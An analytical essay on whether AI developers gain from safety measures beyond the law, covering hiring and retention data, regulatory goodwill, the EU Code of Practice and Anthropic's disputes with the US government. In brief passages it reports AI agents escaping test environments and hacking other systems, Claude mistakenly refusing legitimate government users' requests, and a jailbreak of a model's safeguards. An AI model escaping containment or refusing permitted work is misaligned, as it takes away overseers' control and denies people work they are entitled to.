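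Anthropic described its willingness to pay for safety differently to critics and to investors. In a post on 21 October, Amodei told critics that the company had made expensive sacrifices and was proud of them. Five days later Anthropic published its prospectus, which in Mowshowitz's reading played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety and tried to make it sound like a normal company. Amodei had reason to stress the sacrifices when answering safety campaigners, and Anthropic had reason to minimise them when selling shares. The prospectus deserves somewhat more weight as a guide to future conduct, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Amodei's post gives the fuller account of what Anthropic had already given up.

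## Whether a safety reputation helps to hire and keep staff

When a company publicises what it gives up for safety, the people it wants to hire may hear about it too. Those who care how an employer behaves may apply more readily, accept less pay, stay longer or work harder. Any of these saves the company money, and the savings are H in the sum used to work out whether exceeding the legal minimum is profitable. The imaginary developer with the loss-making classifier needed to save $20 million a year on staff to break even. If its payroll were $1 billion, it could do this by paying staff 2% less than they could earn elsewhere. But staff judge the company as a whole, so a developer with ten unprofitable safeguards would have to cover all ten losses from the same saving on staff.

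Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, gave two reasons why how a company treats outsiders might matter to its staff. Workers may find more meaning in a job at a company that does good. They may also take its good conduct as a sign that it will treat them fairly, which appeals even to people who don't care about the cause.

### Experiments on applications and pay

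The economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry business and hired 170 part-time workers in 12 American cities, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. People who enquired about the job received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour, and some of the emails also said that the work would benefit underprivileged children. Mentioning the children raised the number of interested people by 26%, while the higher wage raised it by 33%. Recruits who had read about the children also worked faster and for more hours. Women in this group were 40% more productive, and men did more accurate work but no more of it.

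Burbano measured how much pay workers would give up. In the first experiment, 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. A computer then drew a payment at random, and only workers whose minimum was no higher than that could do the job, so overstating the minimum gained them nothing. Workers who had first read about the company's donations to charity asked for about 12% less than the others, a difference that was only marginally significant. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers. Reading about the donations reduced the extra amount they asked for, compared with other workers, from about 7 cents to less than 1 cent.

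In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who read that the company aimed to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. A few very high bids explain part of the gap, which shrank to around $30 when Burbano removed the extremes and adjusted for the bidders' experience. The message also promised excellent service to consumers, so some bidders may have responded to that.

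Mechanical Turk workers who saw the donations as a sign of a trustworthy employer asked for the least money. This suggests that trust mattered more than altruism, although the survey evidence is only correlational. If Burbano was right, a laboratory's safety record could attract engineers who never think about catastrophic risk, as long as they believe a company that keeps its promises to the public will also keep its promises to them.

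A researcher who chooses a laboratory commits far more than a freelancer does. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, studied careers using official records of Sweden's whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people to rate 95 sectors for environmental sustainability, then compared men in the same occupation with similar education and scores on Swedish military recruitment tests. Men in the most sustainable fifth of sectors earned about 8% less, and other methods gave gaps between 5% and 10%. Shorter hours did not explain the gap, and later pay rises did not close it.

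The most useful comparison for AI is between companies in the same industry. Employees of the companies with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than others in their industry. A gap of that size would save the imaginary developer $40 million a year and turn its $20 million loss into a $20 million profit. But the ratings concern pollution rather than AI safety, and companies with good ratings may offer other advantages that do not appear in the Swedish records.

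### When good works backfire

Staff who feel they are doing good may work less honestly. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people online and paid part of the wage in advance, which made it easy to take the money and skip the work. When the company announced charitable donations, 24% more workers shirked. List and Momeni attributed this to moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. The effect was largest when the company said it was donating on the workers' behalf.

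Cheating rose by 25% when the company moved 5% of workers' wages into donations and by 53% when it moved 29%, according to Chicago Booth. An employer that uses its reputation to pay less may therefore lose some of the saving through poorer work. But the evidence is mixed. Burbano and Chiles (2018) surveyed full-time American workers and found that they felt less inclined to lie to an employer that did good, because they would feel worse about it.

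Workers also care about motives. Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier found that a company impressed workers more when it simply gave to charity than when it gave after market research had shown that donations were good for business. An AI developer that defends its safeguards to investors by saying they are profitable may make those safeguards less appealing to potential recruits.

### Who hires from whom

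The best-known figures on AI laboratories come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks career histories to help the companies it invests in recruit, and so gains when its data look valuable. Of the people hired between 2021 and early 2023, Anthropic still employed 80% two years later, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely in the case of DeepMind.

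A safety reputation explains the two-year retention figures poorly. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its recruits as Anthropic and a far larger share than OpenAI, though its safety grade from the Future of Life Institute was slightly lower than OpenAI's. Among large technology companies, Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were best at keeping engineers, according to SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), and none of them built its reputation on AI safety. The movement of staff from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic looks more striking, but TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported that SignalFire expected some of it, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team.

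More recently, the British company Zeki Data used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left. SignalFire's 2025 count for engineers was much lower, with Anthropic hiring only 2.68 for each one who left, according to Tech Today's *SignalFire*, which took the figure from the Wall Street Journal.

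| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure, 2025 (Zeki) | Engineers hired per departure, 2025 (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | 2.07 |

Anthropic ranks first in both counts, but its ratio is almost four times OpenAI's in Zeki's count and about 1.2 times in SignalFire's. Zeki and SignalFire may define an engineer differently, and neither has access to the laboratories' personnel records.

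Fast growth also raises a company's ratio of hires to departures, even if its staff are no more likely to stay. Zeki estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. A team of 100 that grows by 152% and makes 22 hires per departure takes on about 159 people and loses 7, or 4% of its average size that year. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 118 hires and 21 departures, or 14%. If Zeki's ratios are right, Anthropic's advantage remains after allowing for growth. The calculation is rough because it combines growth rates averaged over several years with ratios for 2025.

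Part of even that advantage may come from many of Anthropic's staff having joined too recently to have had much time to leave. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that half of the company's staff had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

SignalFire's two-year figure describes a workforce very different from Anthropic's today. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and reason. Anthropic now employs more than 5,000 people. SignalFire (2026) published no new comparison of individual laboratories in its annual report, but concluded that frontier laboratories are increasingly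 staffed like large technology companies.

### Meta's offers in 2025

When Meta recruited for a new superintelligence laboratory in the summer of 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's salaries, saying that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that staff were staying anyway.

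虎嗅's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), an article on a Chinese business website, reported that Anthropic had lost only two people to Meta. It also reported that 44 people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine had gone the other way, a ratio of about five to one, compared with SignalFire's eight to one. It gave no source for these numbers.

If the count of two is right, the saving could be large. OpenAI offered its staff retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and more stock than its competitors did, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. A laboratory that can keep its researchers without matching such offers avoids paying similar sums to all of them. But Meta had the weakest safety grade of the four companies, so researchers who turned it down may have been rejecting Meta in particular. They may also have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more than Meta's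 offer.

### Shares, colleagues and freedom to publish

Anthropic's shares are the strongest rival explanation for its success in hiring. The company's valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026, passing OpenAI's, according to 虎嗅. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly for stock in companies that had not yet gone public, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They also mentioned cash offers, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. In August, 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了：新人都是冲钱来的！AI巨头最大危机不是算力，是留人* (2026), a Chinese technology report, said that Amodei had warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission.

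Where people went after leaving DeepMind is a rough test of whether a safety reputation attracts staff. In the year to August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Safety reputation could explain why Anthropic came first, but not why Meta, with its low safety grade, drew more of them than OpenAI. Money easily explains Meta's result. Either safety reputation or money could explain why Anthropic ranked above OpenAI, since Anthropic had both the better safety grade and the faster-rising shares.

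Good researchers also attract one another. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI within a day of Jumper's announcement. These moves are not evidence that the researchers shared a view of safety.

DeepMind's publishing rules may also have pushed people out. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo for some sensitive papers, to stop competitors benefiting from its research. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, said that staff flows worsened at around the same time. DeepMind's motive was commercial, but holding back papers because they might help attackers would frustrate the same scientists, so a company may lose staff because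 of some safeguards.

Economists could separate the appeal of safety from these other attractions by copying Hedblom's experiment. A laboratory could describe the same job at the same pay to all applicants, but mention its safety commitments to only half. No laboratory has published such a test. The months after Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 may provide a weaker test, because staff who stayed mainly for the shares will have less reason to remain once they can sell.

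### What OpenAI lost

Evidence that a poor safety reputation drives people away is easier to find, because some of those who leave explain why. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. In 2024, OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for keeping a future superintelligence under control. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. By August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months, according to Fortune (2024). The same article reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks.

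In February 2026, another researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, fearing it could manipulate users. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan for erotic content. The company said the executive had discriminated against a male colleague, which the executive called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

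On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press report "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (October 2026) gives both accounts.

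OpenAI had also fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Outsiders, including job candidates, cannot tell whether the company punished dissent or enforced ordinary confidentiality in either case. If candidates are like Burbano's workers, trust in the employer matters to them, so a disputed dismissal may deter them even if OpenAI's account is correct.

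These losses were mainly in safety research. OpenAI's research and engineering staff as a whole still roughly doubled each year, so a damaged safety reputation did not stop it from recruiting. It may have had to pay recruits more, and its large bonuses are consistent with that, but rivals' offers would have raised its pay anyway. Krueger and colleagues found that companies in Sweden paid higher wages in years when bad news damaged their reputation on environmental, social or governance matters.

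### The strain inside Anthropic

Anthropic's reputation came under pressure as it prepared to sell shares. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). That month Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the AI industry because of the risks. Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Letting a senior manager side with such critics may make a company more attractive to people who share their worries, though a company that fires them keeps its secrets more easily.

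Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who had joined in October 2024 and led a team building research infrastructure, left at about the same time. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) reported in December on Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues. Zarkesh still considered the founders sincere but was no longer sure that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh wrote that the company had first debated whether to improve AI capabilities at all, then tried to keep up with the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to treat AI that improves itself as a goal worth pursuing. According to the letter, staff found it hard to win approval for any decision that might put Anthropic behind, and easy to justify loosening a safeguard. They also needed to think badly of competitors, especially OpenAI, to justify the race.

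If Zarkesh was right, Anthropic's recruiting advantage depends partly on how its rivals look. Disillusioned OpenAI staff could move to Anthropic in 2024 because it seemed safer. Coxon left Anthropic but saw no laboratory worth joining in 2026, so did not go to a competitor.

Former allies outside Anthropic had also turned against it. On 19 November, the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested at its San Francisco headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had tried to get companies to compete on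 safety.

A handful of resignations among 5,000 people is a small share even compared with the 4% of researchers and engineers that Anthropic seems to have lost in 2025. The resignations of Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh may still be a warning about who leaves first. People who joined for the mission have the most reason to leave when they stop believing in it, while those who joined for the money will stay as long as the shares do well. Zeki gathered its data in August, before the two September resignations and the listing, so the data cannot show whether more people left afterwards.

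### What scarce staff are worth

Only a small group of researchers and engineers know how to train the most capable models. Nolan wrote that their work can determine how quickly a laboratory improves its models and how easily it attracts new recruits. Companies that plan to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing have good reason to pay these people millions, since using the computers slightly better can be worth more than the salary.

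A laboratory may therefore gain more from releasing models sooner than from paying staff less. Suppose the imaginary developer, with yearly revenue of $10 billion and a 50% margin, hires better staff and releases a model one month earlier. If the model raises sales by 5%, the extra month brings in about $42 million in sales and $21 million in profit, enough to cover the classifier's yearly loss. If it raises sales by 20%, the month adds about $83 million in profit. These sums assume that the developer has the computing power to serve the extra customers.

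Google's experience suggests that losing staff has only a weak or delayed effect on how fast a firm develops models. DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and 13 of the 29 people named as authors on its main AlphaFold paper have left. Yet in October it released a strong new model, Gemini 4 Carbon. DeepMind was still hiring more people than it lost and could draw on Google's money and computers. The people who left in the summer had also probably done much of their work on the model already, so the effect of losing them may appear only in later releases.

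## Whether governments favour firms that do more than the law asks

A careful developer may also hope for better treatment from the government. This is G in the sum for working out whether a safeguard pays. Officials may trust the firm more, inspect it less or fine it less, a benefit called regulatory goodwill. Voluntary safeguards may also change the law, either by persuading voters and politicians that they don't need a stricter rule or by showing officials that one would be cheap to meet. A stricter rule would suit a firm whose rivals would struggle to meet it.

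Most of the evidence comes from American pollution control, but there have been two tests in AI since 2025. The European Union offered benefits to developers that signed a voluntary code, and the American government blacklisted Anthropic after it kept two limits on how the military could use Claude.

### Fewer inspections and smaller penalties

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Members that missed the targets faced no penalty. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) found that members polluted less and that inspectors visited them less often after they joined. Innes and Sam concluded that firms joined partly because they expected fewer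 inspections.

The EPA may have got little in return for rewarding members with relaxed inspections. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) compared members' emissions with the trend before the programme began, and concluded that the decline continued that trend and was not caused by the programme. If they were right, the firms would have made the cuts anyway.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied another EPA policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that regulators moved inspections away from plants that reported themselves. Those plants then complied better and polluted less, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. But in the earlier *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that plants were more likely to report themselves when inspectors had visited recently or the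 agency had taken action against them, which suggests that companies seek goodwill mainly from regulators they have reason to fear.

An AI developer in the United States can therefore win little goodwill of this kind. No American agency routinely inspects AI companies, so none can reward a firm by inspecting it less often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models only by agreement.

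### Heading off a stricter law

Firms can gain far more by preempting a law than by avoiding an inspection. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled preemption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and campaign for a law, which costs them time and money. If they do, both sides lobby, and the outcome shapes the law.

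Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them $30 million, leaving them $70 million better off. If firms voluntarily provide safeguards worth $70 million, the law would add only $30 million, the cost of the campaign, so consumers have no reason to start one. The firms do less than the law would have required, consumers are no worse off, and both sides save the cost of lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues also found that toxic releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups and a campaign was therefore more likely.

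Experiments have tested whether voluntary measures weaken support for a law. Malhotra (2019) described a study with Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz that surveyed environmental activists, political officials and ordinary citizens. Participants first said how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then read that either half or all of the companies might instead voluntarily use containers with either 30% or 70% recycled content, and answered the original question again.

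The researchers used the answers to simulate political contests over regulation.

| What companies do voluntarily | Contests in which supporters of regulation dominate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| All adopt the weak measure | 16% |
| All adopt the strong measure | 4% |

When only half of the companies adopted the strong measure, it made only a slight difference. Malhotra suggested that people may accept self-regulation as a substitute for a law only when the whole industry takes part, and warned that industry-wide greenwashing may therefore work.

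A developer that is much more careful than its rivals resembles the companies that adopted the strong measure without the rest of their industry. If people think about AI as they think about packaging, its extra safeguards do almost nothing to prevent a law, and weak promises from every company would do more. The White House commitments, which nobody was responsible for checking, were close to such promises. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, but it has many reasons for that besides the commitments.

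Packaging is easier to judge than AI, however. The participants read, as fact, how many companies would take part and how much recycled plastic they would use, but voters have no such figures for AI safeguards. One serious accident could also destroy the impression that the industry can regulate itself.

### Showing that a stricter law is affordable

Governments often raise a standard to the level of the firms that exceed it, and some of those firms ask for the increase. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, gave DuPont and the oil company Arco as examples. A firm trying to prevent a law would not ask for a higher standard.

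In Denicolò's model, the government wants to require a clean technology only if the technology is cheap, but it doesn't know the cost. The two firms know it, and one can use the technology more cheaply than the other. In the first of two periods there is no rule, and the more efficient firm decides whether to adopt the technology anyway. The government sees the decision, revises its estimate of the cost and chooses whether to require the technology of both firms in the second period.

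These figures are invented but follow one of the versions Denicolò discussed, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. The price is 30 minus the two firms' total output, and the dirty technology costs nothing to run. The clean technology adds either 3 or 6 to the efficient firm's cost per unit, and 9 more than that to its rival's, so 12 or 15.

| Efficient firm's profit per period | Clean technology is cheap (3) | Clean technology is expensive (6) |
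|---|---|---|
| Neither firm adopts it | 100 | 100 |
| Only the efficient firm adopts it | 64 | 36 |
| The law requires both to adopt it | 144 | 121 |
| Net result of going first and getting the law | +8 | −43 |

If the technology is cheap, the efficient firm loses 36 by going first and then gains 44 from the law, because the rival's profit falls from 100 to 9. If the technology is expensive, the firm would lose 64 and gain only 21. It therefore goes first only when the technology is cheap, so the government can infer the cost from the firm's choice. Suppose the dirty technology does damage worth 160 per period. Counting customers' benefits, profits and damage, society gets 240 without the law. With the law, it gets 265.5 if the technology is cheap and 209.5 if it is expensive, so the government wants the law only if the technology is cheap.

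The efficient firm profits from the law in both cases, since 144 and 121 are both more than 100. It would therefore lobby for the law whatever the cost, so the government learns nothing from its lobbying. The government can learn only from an action that is expensive for the firm, and even that can mislead it if the law will last much longer than the voluntary period. In this example, a firm with the expensive technology would also gain by going first if the second period counted for a little more than three times as much as the first. Denicolò showed that firms may then exceed the minimum even when a tougher law would make society worse off.

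The history of safety frameworks looks more like signalling than preemption, since California made compulsory what developers were already doing voluntarily. Either companies hoped to prevent a law and their frameworks helped to shape one instead, or some companies wanted that result. But firms may also have published the frameworks because they expected a law and wanted to be ready. Denicolò noted the same problem in research on American appliance and air pollution rules, where researchers could not tell whether firms had acted early to influence the rules or to prepare for them.

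### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers favourable treatment in writing to firms that sign it. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but the Code explains duties in the AI Act that are mandatory. Signatories can show that they obey the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to convince the EU's AI Office in some other way.

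The European Commission promised companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI less paperwork and more legal certainty. It warned that companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information. It also said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider commitments made in the Code when it sets a fine.

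More than two dozen companies signed the Code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI objected that parts of the Code would harm innovation and signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in its own way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

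If Kaplan was right, signing the Code means exceeding the legal minimum, and a company should sign only if the goodwill is worth the extra duties. A discount on fines gives a rough idea of what that goodwill is worth. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.4 billion. If the fourth quarter matched the third, its sales for the year would be about $50 billion and its maximum fine, at 3%, about $1.5 billion. A one-fifth discount for signatories would save $300 million. If the chance of such a fine were 1% a year, the discount would be worth $3 million a year. Savings on paperwork could easily be worth more.

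Signing the Code is also a poor guide to how careful a company is. Mistral signed all of it but came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral may do more than it publishes, since signatories send much of what they write under the Code to the AI Office, not the public. If it doesn't, the Commission is offering the same benefits to the most and least careful companies in Europe.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August, and its first known targets have been signatories. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports". On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped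 from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

This doesn't show that signing the Code was useless. The two companies had reported serious incidents, which a regulator would probably investigate whoever was responsible. But their disclosures may have made the investigations easier to start, whereas the EPA moved inspections away from plants that reported themselves. A company that hid a similar escape would so far have had less trouble with the Commission. Any reward for signing would appear later, in the size of a fine or the tone of the investigation, and there is no public record comparing the Commission's treatment of Meta with its treatment of these two companies.

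### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic's relationship with the US government began well. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic made a special version, Claude Gov, for national security work. The company allowed the military to use its models for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. It prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, although no law required either limit.

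The limits did not stop the Pentagon from clearing Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. The main account of these events is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

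| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude |
| 9 January 2026 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
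| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth orders military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Lin suspends the measures before her court |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation |
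| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the government |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The lost contract was worth $100 million a year, about 0.3% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The label was potentially much more expensive, because it could drive away companies that also worked for the government. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

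More than 100 business customers soon contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that agency has nothing to do with defence.

The label legally restricted less than Hegseth had announced. Government lawyers told the California court that one of the designations would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But a contractor that had read Hegseth's post might already have dropped Claude.

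Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which nobody outside the company can check. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter, when one designation remained in force, but it might have risen faster without the label. The surge in Claude's downloads is unlikely to have replaced that much business, since making up $3 billion would take 12.5 million people subscribing for a year at $20 a month.

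### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and different courts reviewed the two designations. Section 3252, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military networks, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

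The government's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted to restrict the Pentagon beyond what the law required, had asked for an approval role in operations and had become hostile in the press. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Michael feared that the company might disable or alter the model during a war.

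Anthropic replied that it could not do so. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the government did not dispute this. By August the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech.

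In the case under the 2018 law, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The company cannot alter a model the Pentagon already uses, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions.

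| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Can a supplier's open restrictions make it a supply chain risk? | No, under section 3252 | Yes, under the 2018 law |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
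| Result | Struck down the designation, the federal ban and the ban on contractors | The designation stands |

Although the two courts reached different results, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagreed mainly about the government's motive, and each found evidence for its view in the same few weeks of events.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also relied on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using its ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result. Such mistaken refusals still helped the government argue that Claude was unreliable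 in war.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling makes it riskier for military suppliers to add safeguards to their contracts, because they could lose much more than the contract.

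The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on Anthropic's request for a rehearing by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the request, citing its reversal of pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

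### The export-control order

The government acted against Anthropic again in June, after a period of cooperation. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the abilities of its Mythos model before announcing it in April. It later gave government partners access and helped national security agencies, free of charge, to secure critical software. On 17 April Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House, according to the court record. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos around the same time, less than two months after the president told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

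On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details, according to Anthropic's statement, quoted in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly raised the problem.

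Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws that experts already knew about, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It saw no evidence of a jailbreak that would defeat all of Fable's safeguards and thought narrower ones were unavoidable. White House officials suggested the company's leaders had been careless about legitimate security concerns. Senior Anthropic staff flew to Washington that weekend to argue that the order was a misunderstanding.

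The shutdown had ended by 31 August, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, so it lasted at most eleven weeks and possibly far less. If Fable would have added 10% to the second quarter's sales, each week off the market cost about $90 million. The total cost could be from under $100 million to about $1 billion, depending mostly on how long the shutdown lasted.

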